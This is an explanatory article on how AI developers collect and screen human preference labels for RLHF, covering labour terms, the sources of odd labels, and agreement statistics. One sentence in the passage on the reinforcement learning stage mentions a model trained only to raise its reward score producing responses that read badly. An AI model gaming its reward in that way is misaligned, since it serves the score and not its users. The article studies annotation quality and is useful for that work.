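# Screening crowdworkers who label preferences for AI training

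## How preference labels are collected and used

Companies that build chatbots and other language models pay people to read two answers to the same request and say which is better. Each judgment is a preference label, and the people who make them are annotators, also called crowdworkers, contractors, raters or labellers. The labels are used in a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which did much to turn language models from programs that continue a text into assistants that answer questions. Because the finished model depends on these labels, companies screen annotators by testing candidates, inspecting work as it comes in, and dropping people whose labels look unreliable.

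Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the basic method in three steps. A developer first trains a language model to follow instructions. The developer then collects preference labels and trains a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, the developer trains the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

### One comparison from start to finish

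In an example adapted from Lambert, a user writes that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. One response bluntly tells them to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The other opens with sympathy and suggests a single practice run and then some rest.

The prompt is the user's message, and developers get prompts in different ways. The prompts for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, were mostly requests that customers had typed into OpenAI's service (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had its annotators write their own messages in an early project, according to *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what the makers of six model families disclose about this kind of training. The developer then runs each prompt through a model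 several times, and the responses differ because generation is partly random.

Anthropic's annotators chatted with the model, saw two responses at each turn and chose which one to continue with. OpenAI's annotators ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst, and the researchers broke each ranking into pairs. Nine responses make 36 pairs, so ranking produces labels efficiently, but one careless ranking can affect up to 36 of them. Anthropic also asked how strong each preference was, but used the answers only to discard the weakest preferences. It counted the remaining comparisons equally, whether the annotator had found one response far better or only somewhat better.

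If the annotator picks the sympathetic response, the training example consists of the prompt, that response and the rejected one. The standard training formula has no term for who made the choice, how long they took, or whether another annotator would have chosen differently.

The reward model is usually itself a language model, with a small extra layer that turns its reading of a prompt and response into a single number, the score. To connect scores with choices, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If the two responses have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that an annotator prefers response 1 is

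$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_1-r_2))}$$

Suppose the reward model gives the sympathetic response a score of 2 and the blunt one a score of 1. The gap is 1, so the predicted share of annotators who would choose the sympathetic response is $1/(1+\exp(-1))$, or about 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%.

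Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's choice. If the model scores the sympathetic response 1 point higher than the blunt one, the penalty is 0.31 when the annotator chose the sympathetic response and 1.31 when they chose the blunt one. The adjustment to the scores is proportional to the probability that the model gave to the rejected response, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. A label that contradicts the reward model therefore moves it nearly three times as far as one that agrees with it. This larger adjustment helps if the reward model was wrong, but does harm if the label was wrong.

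The annotators take no part in the next stage. The language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation) makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. They also penalised the language model for drifting too far from its starting point, because a model trained only to raise its score ends up producing high-scoring responses that read badly. They trained the reward model on labels for about 33,000 prompts and used 31,000 prompts without human labels in the last step. So the choice about the presentation can affect replies about job interviews and exams, which no annotator compared.

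Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same labelled pairs but no separate reward model (Liu, Wang and colleagues, *How Humans Help LLMs*, 2025). It trains the language model directly to raise the probability of each chosen response relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model.

### Who does the work

Developers tend to describe their labelling procedures but say little about the people who do the labelling. Chalkidis found only limited information on how developers select and train annotators. Silva reviewed public records for *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, a report for the research organisation SOMO, and counted at least 30 intermediary firms that supply human data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Those firms cover all kinds of data work, including comparing responses. The workforce falls roughly into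 four kinds, and some firms fit more than one.

On an open marketplace, the buyer posts tasks at a set price and registered workers take them. The best-known example is Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005. Anthropic hired annotators there for its early project and later added others from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Annotators are usually paid by the task, and Silva notes that on crowdwork platforms their pay depends on the buyer's approval of the work. The buyer can refuse to pay for a batch and block the annotator from its later tasks, and the platform can close the annotator's account.

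Piece rates also leave much of workers' time unpaid. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 survey of platform workers in the Global South who worked an average of 22.7 hours a week, 7.8 of them unpaid. One cause is training, which workers commonly do in their own time. In *Data Work in Egypt* (2026), a survey of people who do all kinds of data work, respondents earned an average of about $59 a month from platforms for 12.3 hours of work a week, or little more than a dollar an hour.

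Survey panels, such as Prolific, keep a pool of people who have signed up to take part in research. Academics like these panels because a buyer can ask for participants of a certain age, country or language. The buyer typically offers a fixed sum based on how long the task should take, so the pay works out as an hourly rate. The buyer can reject a submission or exclude someone from its own studies, but only the panel's operator can remove a person from the panel.

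Few academic studies publish their pay rates for preference labelling. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), which recruited crowdworkers to compare pieces of code, provides one useful example, though its rates may not be typical. Participants earned €28 an hour for a short qualification task and about €15 an hour for comparisons with written reasons. In the pilot studies, annotators completed about 90 pairs an hour when they only had to enter a number and six an hour when they had to write reasons.

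Managed vendors such as Appen, TELUS Digital and Sama recruit, train and supervise annotators for the buyer. Hourly pay is common. Silva reports that US workers on a Google project at Appen won a rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour after they organised. The vendor decides who stays on the project, but the buyer can complain about an individual or end the whole contract, as Google did with Appen in 2024. A research team can also run such a workforce itself. *InterMT* (2025), a project on conversations that mix text and images, employed 30 full-time annotators in Beijing for an estimated $8.56 to $10.23 an hour.

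Lambert describes how a company buys preference labels. The company and the vendor agree on detailed instructions, and the labels then arrive in weekly batches, typically over six weeks. A smaller contract costs around $500,000. The buyer expects to throw out more of the early batches than the later ones, because the first weeks are spent working out what the instructions mean in practice.

The fourth kind, expert contractors, has grown quickly. Mercor, a San Francisco company, places tens of thousands of doctors, lawyers and other professionals in part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026). They generally earn by the hour, and much of their work is writing model answers or marking criteria rather than comparing responses. Business Insider reported that Mercor's chief executive put its average rate at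 $95 an hour, against about $30 at its rivals Scale AI and Surge AI. Those figures are the company's own claims, and the same article describes contractors who had received offers of $16. Futurism's *Short Changed* reports that those offers came after Mercor ended a labelling project for Meta, which had some 5,000 workers at its peak, and offered people places on a very similar one with base pay cut from $21 to $16.

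Managers at these firms can take a contractor off a project at short notice without involving the client. The supply of work is also irregular. A feature by Josh Dzieza for The Verge and New York Magazine, excerpted in Almost Social (2026), describes contractors who welcome a 7 p.m. announcement of new tasks and then swap tips on staying awake.

Neither piece rates nor hourly pay rewards careful labeling by itself. Annotators on piece rates earn more by deciding faster, and those paid by the hour earn the same whether they label carefully or guess. Any reward for care has to come from checks that the buyer or vendor adds.

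### How far AI systems have replaced annotators

A language model can also compare responses, and developers increasingly use one for this. The obvious reason is price. In *HRLAIF* (2024), using a model to label a prompt with nine responses cost ¥0.35, while using three human annotators to label a single pair cost ¥6.3, 18 times as much. Both the prices and the model, GPT-3.5, are old, and the model was a rather poor judge on some tasks.

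AI labels are still far from fully replacing human ones. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert writes that models have largely taken over from people in writing example answers, but he calls the picture for preference labels mixed. He says AI labels give comparable results in academic experiments, yet the leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Lambert is an informed observer, but he gives no figures for the split between human and AI labels.

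Company documents confirm that people still label preferences. The system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the workers Anthropic engages through data work platforms, in a clause reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which scores the company's disclosures, Anthropic does not reveal what the workers earn, what instructions they get, or what it uses AI-generated data for, so an outsider cannot work out how much of the labeling people do.

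Developers can train a language model on the results of automated checks instead of preference labels when a program can check the answer, as with arithmetic or code that has to pass a test. This probably makes the remaining human work harder to inspect, since comparisons with a clear right answer are the easiest to automate.

### Why the buyer cannot simply mark the work

A firm that pays people to label photographs of cats and dogs can check a sample of the labels for mistakes, because each photograph has a correct label. Liu and colleagues give two reasons why this method does not carry over to preference labels.

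First, most comparisons have no answer key. Liu and colleagues treat a careful label as one draw from the preferences of a whole population. If 73% of people prefer the sympathetic response about the presentation, about 27 in 100 careful annotators will pick the blunt one. A buyer that grades labels by the majority view would count those choices as errors, even though the annotators made no mistake. The buyer could ask its own staff to label the same pair, but their labels would also be opinions, though perhaps better informed, and the staff may disagree among themselves. Some comparisons have a right answer, for instance when one response gets a date wrong. These are useful for testing annotators, but they reveal little about how someone judges tone or helpfulness.

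The finished model mixes the labels of many people, which makes one person's effect hard to isolate. Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 annotators. If each had supplied an equal share, a single careless one would have accounted for 2.5% of the labels. To measure that person's effect directly, the developer would have to repeat the whole training process without their labels and compare the two models. Checking every annotator would mean doing this about 40 times. The differences would be small, and developers judge models on dozens of measures, which may not all change in the same direction.

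The evidence also comes late, because on Lambert's timetable the buyer hopes to see the language model improve by the fourth or fifth week of a six-week contract, when most of the labels have already arrived. If the model has not improved, careless annotators are one of several possible causes. The instructions may have been vague, or the buyer's team may not yet know how to train on such data.

Buyers therefore rely on indirect evidence, mainly how an annotator does on test items and how often they agree with other people. A careful annotator with unusual tastes can do poorly on both and so look careless.

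## Bad judgements and honest disagreement

A preference label can look wrong to a buyer for at least six reasons. The annotator may have paid too little attention, lacked the skill, misread the guidelines, shared a bias with many other people, cheated, or sincerely disagreed. The remedy depends on the reason. Explaining the guidelines again helps someone who misread them but not someone who wasn't paying attention, and someone who sincerely disagreed may need no remedy. The label alone doesn't show which reason applies, so it often helps to ask what would have led the annotator to choose the other response.

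### Six sources of odd labels

Inattention is the simplest cause of bad judgements. If one response merely repeats the user's question and the other answers it, an annotator who picks the repetition has probably not read it, and would change the label after reading it properly. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case from PRISM, a public dataset in which people score chatbot responses. One annotator gave the same repetition of a question 47 points on one occasion and 1 on another.

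Careful reading is not enough if an annotator lacks the skill to judge a response. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied pairs of responses that annotators disagreed on. In one pair, the user wanted an algorithm for finding a generator, a number whose powers produce every member of a certain group of integers. One response proposed the Sieve of Eratosthenes, a method for listing prime numbers. Someone who has never studied number theory can reread that response several times without noticing the mistake.

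Misread guidelines are harder to spot, because the annotator may be careful and competent. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative, emotionally supportive or actionable. If the intended meaning is actionable, an annotator who takes the word to mean comforting may choose the sympathetic reply to the panicking speaker even when the blunt one contains better advice. Showing the annotator the same pair a week later will not expose the problem, because they will make the same choice again. They would change the label only if someone explained the intended meaning.

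The usual example of a shared bias is a preference for long answers. In the data that Zhang and colleagues examined, one user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response listed factors to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Annotators are biased if they choose the long response because length looks like effort, even though they would not want to read it themselves. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this bias alongside one towards fluent but wrong answers. But Zhang and colleagues found that individuals often disagree about how much detail they want, even though annotators as a whole lean towards length. Some annotators who chose the long response presumably wanted the detail.

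A cheat might pick the left-hand response for every pair. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, quote a worker on the labelling platform Outlier who complained that people "tried to cheat and scam the system". Unlike inattention, cheating is deliberate, so a cheat will try to work out where the checks are. A cheat can also work carefully. For example, an annotator who wants the finished chatbot to recommend a friend's company could read two product recommendations closely and then lie about which is better.

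Finally, annotators can sincerely disagree. When another user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one response said that physical discipline is never acceptable, and the other listed some methods. Two annotators can read both responses, know a lot about pets, understand the guidelines and still choose differently.

Label noise means labels that differ from those the annotator would have given if they had been careful and understood the guidelines. It comes from inattention, misread guidelines and cheating. Disagreement means that annotators who all judged carefully gave different labels. The number-theory mistake is not noise in this sense, because more care would not have changed it, and the same is true of many labels that reflect a shared bias. Removing noise would therefore leave some bad labels in the data.

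Researchers have tried to estimate how much of the variation is honest. Zhang and colleagues looked at two public datasets of preference labels, each with several annotators per pair, and found clear splits in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. After reading samples of these pairs, they linked more than 75% of the disagreements to matters such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt, and concluded that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than error. Their method doesn't quite support that conclusion, because careless annotators would also disagree. Four people choosing at random would split on about seven pairs out of eight, and the researchers could still find differences in length or complexity between the responses in those pairs.

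Ghafouri and colleagues instead compared annotators with themselves. In PRISM they found 44 cases in which someone had scored exactly the same exchange more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that the annotator had no real preference in 25 of these cases and had made one up on the spot in another 14. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. This doesn't fit neatly into any of the six kinds, because a careful score for a greeting is hard to define. The researchers report that such inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks, so carelessness is probably not the whole explanation. However, they used the content of an exchange to decide whether a preference was absent or improvised, so a greeting counts as "no preference" almost by definition.

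### A formula for carelessness

Liu and colleagues, in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model an annotator's care with one number, the attention rate $\eta$. For each pair, let $p$ be the share of the whole population that would prefer response 1. With probability $\eta$ the annotator judges the pair carefully, and then chooses response 1 with probability $p$. Otherwise the annotator flips a coin. Adding the two routes to response 1 gives

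$$P(\text{chooses response 1}) = \eta p + \frac{1-\eta}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(p - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

The right-hand form shows that carelessness pulls every probability towards 50%. If 73% of people prefer the sympathetic reply, an annotator with an attention rate of 0.8 chooses it 68% of the time, and one with an attention rate of 0 chooses it half the time. A random guess has a 50% chance of matching the label the annotator would have given with care, so an annotator who guesses on 20% of pairs reverses only about 10% of their labels.

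The formula uses the same $\eta$ for every pair, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. A tired annotator probably skips the 356-word responses more often than the 53-word ones.

Liu, Cai and colleagues give a second version, which builds carelessness into the Bradley-Terry formula that turns a gap between two scores into a probability. They multiply the gap by a number $\theta$ between 0 and 1:

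$$P(\text{chooses response 1}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\theta(r_1-r_2))}$$

At $\theta = 1$ this is the ordinary formula. As $\theta$ falls the curve flattens, and at 0 the annotator chooses at random. The two versions can agree on close calls and differ widely on easy ones, as these worked figures for the chance of choosing the better response show:

| Gap in scores | Careful annotator | Coin-flip version, $\eta = 0.5$ | Flattened version, $\theta = 0.5$ |
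|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 62% | 62% |
| 3 | 95% | 73% | 82% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 75% | 95% |

In the coin-flip version, an annotator with an attention rate of 0.5 can't exceed 75% accuracy, however bad the worse response is. This describes someone who sometimes doesn't look at the screen. The flattened version describes someone who skims, noticing glaring failures but missing finer differences. A buyer who tested both annotators only on very easy pairs would catch the one who sometimes doesn't look, but would probably pass the skimmer.

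Both versions describe inattention. They also describe the laziest cheating, because always picking the left-hand response amounts to flipping a coin if the software shuffles the order. They only partly describe lack of expertise, which Liu and colleagues name as one cause of poor labels. The formulas fit an annotator who doesn't know the answer and guesses, but not one who believes a confident wrong answer. That annotator may choose the worse response well over half the time, which neither formula allows for any permitted value of $\eta$ or $\theta$.

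Neither formula accounts for misread guidelines or careful lying, because these push labels steadily in one direction. Shared bias is missed for a different reason. If most people choose the long answer in the necklace example out of habit, that habit is already part of $p$, and a perfectly attentive annotator reproduces it. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, separates systematic from random variation because only systematic variation has a structure that a model can learn. A reward model can therefore learn a bias that is not a fault under either formula.

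The coin-flip version also can't represent an annotator whose sincere tastes differ consistently from the population's, because it treats each careful label as a random draw from the population. Suppose 73% of the population prefers response 1 on each of 100 pairs, and an annotator with unusual tastes reads them all with full attention and prefers response 1 on 60. Solving $0.5 + 0.23\eta = 0.6$ gives an attention rate of about 0.43, so the buyer would conclude that the annotator had guessed on more than half the pairs. If the annotator had chosen response 1 on only 40 pairs, the equation would give a negative attention rate. The closest permitted value is 0, which is also the rate for someone who read none of the responses.

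Even careless errors may lean in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. The researchers take this as evidence that inconsistent annotators tend to be more permissive. Part of the gap may come from the scale, though, since an annotator who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

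### What the label is for

A buyer has to decide what a label should measure before calling it wrong. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, place labelling tasks on a scale of subjectivity. They treat disagreement as noise when a task has one right answer, such as counting how often the name Susan appears in a document. They would keep and study disagreement about whether language is sexist, because that judgement draws on the annotator's own experience and beliefs. A preference label can involve both kinds of judgement, for instance when the response with the better tone also gets a date wrong.

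Others draw the line without reference to the task. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) counts disagreement as legitimate when annotators agree on which response is better but differ on how good each one is. It counts labels that contradict the preference itself as errors. By this rule, one of the two people who disagreed about disciplining a pet made a mistake. By contrast, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) argue in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that legitimate disagreement has value in itself and that datasets should preserve it.

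In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) proposes choosing between such positions according to which of three roles the annotators play.

In the extension model, annotators stand in for the designers, who do not have time to judge every pair. A label is wrong if the designers would have chosen the other response, and they can overrule it without argument. It therefore makes sense to test annotators against the designers' own labels and drop those who differ too much. Coyne places OpenAI's InstructGPT project under this model because its researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study".

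In the evidence model, annotators give the designers information they don't already have. If that information is a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, a label that gets the fact wrong is an error no matter how many people agree with it, and the buyer should look for expertise. If the information is what a community thinks, such as whether people find a song lyric offensive, the buyer needs a representative group, as a pollster does, and an honest minority answer is not an error. Coyne classes Anthropic's early project as an example of this model because the project mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement, although it banned a few whose work was very poor.

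In the authority model, annotators decide how the system should behave, like a small legislature. Their decision gives the designers a reason to act even if the designers think it is mistaken. Coyne accepts that a lone crowdworker lacks this authority. The annotators would have to be a random or representative group, and the company would have to agree to be bound by their decision, which it seldom does explicitly. He also notes that few preference datasets have a representative enough pool of annotators, so this role is still an aspiration for most existing data.

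A company cannot coherently combine authority with extension, because it would be claiming that the public had decided while removing members of the public who disagreed with the company. Coyne recommends splitting the work up instead, with evidence about facts used for factual accuracy, evidence about preferences for offensiveness, and authority for political controversies. For style he recommends mainly extension, because he thinks a company may choose how its own product talks. This would cost more than collecting one overall preference. Somebody would also have to decide how much each part counts when they conflict, which Coyne leaves open.

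*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) separates prescriptive annotation, in which people apply a single view set out in the guidelines, from descriptive annotation, in which they report their own views. In prescriptive annotation, disagreement means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were inadequate. Disagreement in descriptive annotation may be a real difference of view or a mistake, and the buyer has no answer key for checking which it is.

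Prescriptive annotation closely matches Coyne's extension model. Descriptive annotation suits both the authority model and evidence about a community's preferences. These two need similar labels, but the company has to follow the labels only under the authority model. Neither approach fits evidence about facts very well. For example, a doctor who checks a dose is neither applying the company's opinion nor reporting a personal feeling.

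Röttger and colleagues showed how much instructions affect agreement by having 60 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group of 20 answered according to their personal feelings, and pairs of them agreed on 74% of posts on average. Pairs in a second group, which had detailed guidelines, agreed on 94%. A third group was asked whether each post met the criteria for hate speech but received only a short definition, and its pairs agreed on 73%. With so little guidance, its members seem to have relied on their own views.

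Although the result concerns hateful posts rather than pairs of chatbot responses, it suggests that a buyer who asks for the more "helpful" response and adds a line of explanation will get descriptive labels, whatever it intended. Coyne similarly complains that the InstructGPT instructions required annotators to ensure that responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without specifying by whose standard. He suggests that such vagueness may partly explain why annotators often agree so little.

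### Three hard cases

An annotator might prefer a fluent answer that gives the wrong dose of a medicine. That label is wrong as evidence about facts, even if nine annotators in ten would make the same choice, but it may be accurate as evidence about what people like. Oddly, the extension model treats the label as correct if the designers would have made the same mistake. Coyne avoids this result by arguing that if the designers want true responses, the buyer should select annotators who can recognise the truth rather than annotators who resemble the designers.

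None of this establishes whether the annotator did a bad job. They may have skipped the number, or read it without knowing that it was wrong. They may also have noticed the mistake and thought the rest of the answer good enough to outweigh it, which would be an honest disagreement about how much an error matters. A short written reason would help distinguish these cases, but would take more time. The textbook's remedies for fluent wrong answers are fact-checking, expert labels and grounding in retrieved sources, none of which requires the buyer to decide who was careless.

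Suppose the guidelines tell annotators to prefer the more thorough response, and an annotator follows them by picking the 356 words about necklaces. Months later, the researchers find that their chatbot answers simple questions with essays. The annotator took care and understood the instruction, so the label is not noise. The researchers may still discard it, since under the extension model they can overrule any label they disagree with, but that is no reason to remove the annotator. Someone who ignored the guideline and chose the short answer would have come closer to what the researchers wanted, but might have lost the job for it.

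High agreement will not reveal such a mistake, because everyone may be following the same bad rule. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of UCLA researchers who worked hard to get consistent ratings of violence on television. Their scheme achieved this, but it put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, so the ratings were unlikely to match what viewers thought.

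The last annotator always prefers refusals. They compare two replies to a user who is designing a video game about overthrowing the US government, and choose the one that declines to help. This could be sincere caution or a belief that the guidelines put safety above everything else. It could also be a shortcut, since many refusals open with an apology and the annotator can stop reading there. Pairs in which both responses refuse would help to distinguish these explanations. A cautious person who reads both refusals may still have consistent views about which is better, but someone who only looks for an apology has no basis for choosing.

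Even if the annotator is sincere, the extension model allows the company to drop them wherever its policy is to help. If the labels are evidence about public preferences, dropping the annotator makes the sample less accurate, and under the authority model it takes away a vote. Coyne limits that vote by requiring a judgement about harm to rest on a reasonable view of what harm is. Refusing to help with the video game probably meets that requirement, but refusing another user's request in the same dataset for a refried beans recipe on grounds of harm does not.

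## Measuring annotators by their agreement with others

A buyer without an answer key can still check whether different people choose the same response. The agreement rate is the share of pairs on which two annotators, or an annotator and a reference such as the buyer's own staff, give the same label. If two people pick the same response in 126 of 200 pairs, their agreement rate is 63%. Whether 63% is good can't be judged from the rate alone, because it depends on how close the responses in each pair were and how much the two people's tastes differ.

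### Correcting for chance

Two people who flip coins will agree on about half of all pairs. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, measures how far agreement exceeds that kind of luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{a-e}{1-e}$$

Here $a$ is the observed agreement rate, and $e$ is the rate at which the two people would agree if each labelled at random, using each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

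For preference labels the formula becomes very simple. If the software shows the two responses in random order, annotators choose the left-hand one about half the time, so $e$ is ½ and kappa is $2a-1$. An agreement rate of 63% is therefore a kappa of 0.26, and 75% is a kappa of 0.5. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, give both figures for experts who compared long research reports, and the two match this shortcut exactly: 71.4% and 0.428. (Theirs is Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two annotators.)

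The agreement rate alone is misleading when one label is much more common than the other. For *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark about when a chatbot should use what it remembers of a user's preferences, two people checked the test material. On one question, one of them accepted all 200 pairs and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but their kappa was 0 because two people who accept nearly everything would agree that often by chance. On another question, they had 97.75% agreement and a kappa of −0.010. A buyer who asks annotators to flag a rare fault should therefore distrust a high agreement rate. Shuffled pairs avoid this problem, and for them kappa gives the same information as the agreement rate.

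### Published rates

The lowest well-known agreement figure, about 63%, comes from Anthropic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) compared crowdworkers' labels with the researchers' own on about 320 pairs. Sampling error alone gives the figure a margin of about five points either way. The researchers also suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model was several points less accurate on these pairs than on the full test set.

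OpenAI's figures are higher. According to Ouyang and colleagues, the annotators who labelled the training data for InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had taken no screening test and supplied no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. For comparison, Ouyang and colleagues cite an earlier OpenAI project on summaries of Reddit posts, in which researchers agreed with one another on 73% of pairs. So if one researcher's labels had served as the answer key, another researcher would have scored 73%. The annotators in that project agreed with the researchers 77% of the time.

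Agreement rates in newer projects are close to this range. Lv and colleagues employed 16 experts, all with at least a master's degree, and had at least three of them judge each of 5,651 pairs of reports. The experts were unanimous on 57.8% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected if three people chose at random. *AttuneBench* (2026), a benchmark for emotional intelligence in conversation, had three raters, and the three pairs of raters agreed on 61.2%, 62.6% and 49.1% of comparisons. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies how chatbots should use memories of a user, ten participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response as before 68.0% of the time.

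| People compared | Material | Agreement rate | $2a-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI researchers with one another, 2020 | Summaries | 73% | 0.46 |
| OpenAI annotators with researchers, 2020 | Summaries | 77% | 0.54 |
| Anthropic crowdworkers with researchers (Bai and colleagues, 2022) | Chat responses | about 63% | 0.26 |
| Screened annotators with one another (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022) | Responses to mostly customer prompts | 72.6% | 0.45 |
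| Unscreened annotators with one another (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022) | Responses to mostly customer prompts | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Experts with one another (Lv and colleagues, 2026) | Research reports | 71.4% | 0.43 |
| Three raters with one another (*AttuneBench*, 2026) | Conversations | 49.1% to 62.6% | −0.02 to 0.25 |
| Ten people with themselves three days later (*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 2026) | Personalised responses | 68.0% | 0.36 |

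The agreement rates in this table are a poor basis for ranking workforces because the pairs differ so much in difficulty. In OpenAI's summaries project, researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and about 80% of the easiest. They agreed on about 95% when they had discussed the comparisons first, which suggests that some of the disagreement came from things that one of them had missed or weighed differently. Lv and colleagues deliberately made their pairs hard. They discarded reports with evident errors and kept only the two best for each query, reasoning that an obvious choice teaches a model little. Their 71.4% might well have been higher if they had included some bad reports.

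The repeat test suggests that even two people with identical tastes would agree only about 68% of the time if each were as changeable as these participants. Participants were more consistent when they had first called one response much better (73.9%) than when they had called it slightly better (58.6%). However, the test had only ten participants, and anyone who switched to the scale's "about the same" option the second time would not count as consistent.

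### How much care shows up in agreement

The coin-flip model from the previous section makes it possible to work out what agreement reveals about carelessness. If a share $p$ of the population prefers response 1, an annotator with attention rate $\eta$ picks it with probability $q = \frac12 + \eta(p-\frac12)$, and a fully careful one picks it with probability $p$. They agree if both pick response 1 or both pick response 2:

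$$P(\text{agree}) = qp + (1-q)(1-p) = \frac12 + 2\left(q-\frac12\right)\left(p-\frac12\right)$$

Writing $\delta$ for the distance of $p$ from ½ and substituting for $q$ gives

$$P(\text{agree}) = \frac12 + 2\eta\delta^2$$

Contested pairs reveal little about an annotator's care because the effect of care on agreement is proportional to $\delta^2$. $\delta$ falls from 0.45 when 95% of people prefer the same response to 0.1 when 60% do, which makes the effect about twenty times smaller. The last column below shows roughly how many shared pairs a buyer would need to tell a fully careful annotator from one who guesses on half the pairs, with a 5% chance of error in each direction.

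| Population's split | Agreement at $\eta = 1$ | Agreement at $\eta = 0.5$ | Shared pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 to 5 | 90.5% | 70% | 37 |
| 73 to 27 | 61% | 55% | 940 |
| 60 to 40 | 52% | 51% | 27,000 |

With the first kind of pair, the buyer could detect within an afternoon an annotator who guesses half the time. With the last kind, the buyer would need nearly as many shared pairs as there were prompts in the dataset used to train InstructGPT's reward model.

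Real preference data contains many pairs on which people are closely divided. Liu and colleagues estimated the population's split on each pair in four datasets and calculated how many labels an inspector would need to check to recognise a careless annotator. In three of the datasets, even an ideal inspector who knew the true split on every pair would need between 100 and 500 labels. In the fourth, Skywork, where most choices were clear, the inspector would need far fewer.

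The formula also shows why nobody can infer carelessness from a published agreement rate alone. Suppose the Anthropic researchers judged with full care and shared the general population's tastes. Their 63% agreement with crowdworkers could then mean that the crowdworkers were perfectly careful and the pairs split the population about 75 to 25. It would fit equally well if the crowdworkers had guessed half the time and the pairs had split the population about 86 to 14.

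Bai and colleagues report that their largest reward model, trained on the crowdworkers' labels, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. The crowdworkers could have made many careless errors that averaged out in training, but the same thing would happen if every crowdworker had been careful. Suppose 73% of careful people prefer one response in a pair and 27% prefer the other. Two careful people then agree 61% of the time, while a model that always picks the more popular response agrees with a careful person 73% of the time. Majority votes have the same advantage. In OpenAI's summaries project, taking the most common label from three annotators raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. With three careful people and a 73-to-27 split, agreement would rise from 61% to 65% without any carelessness.

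So far the reference has had ordinary tastes. Liu and colleagues give the general version, in which an expert prefers response 1 with probability $p_e$:

$$P(\text{agree}) = \frac12 + 2\eta\left(p-\frac12\right)\left(p_e-\frac12\right)$$

More care raises an annotator's agreement with the expert if the expert leans the same way as the population, but lowers it if the expert leans the other way, because the product is then negative. In the first section's example of the panicking speaker, 73% of people prefer the sympathetic reply. If the expert would choose it only 30% of the time, a fully careful annotator would agree with the expert on 41% of such pairs, while somebody who flipped coins would agree on 50%. Liu and colleagues think it unlikely that an expert would oppose the population on most pairs. That seems right for a general dataset, but less obviously so for a dataset about one kind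 of judgement, such as tone or refusals, on which a company's staff may share a settled view.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

When annotators are compared with one another instead of with an expert, the partner may be careless too. If two people share the population's tastes and have attention rates $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$, they agree with probability $\frac12 + 2\eta_1\eta_2\delta^2$. Two people who each guess half the time agree on only 60% of pairs that split the population 95 to 5, and that figure doesn't show which of them is responsible for the low agreement.

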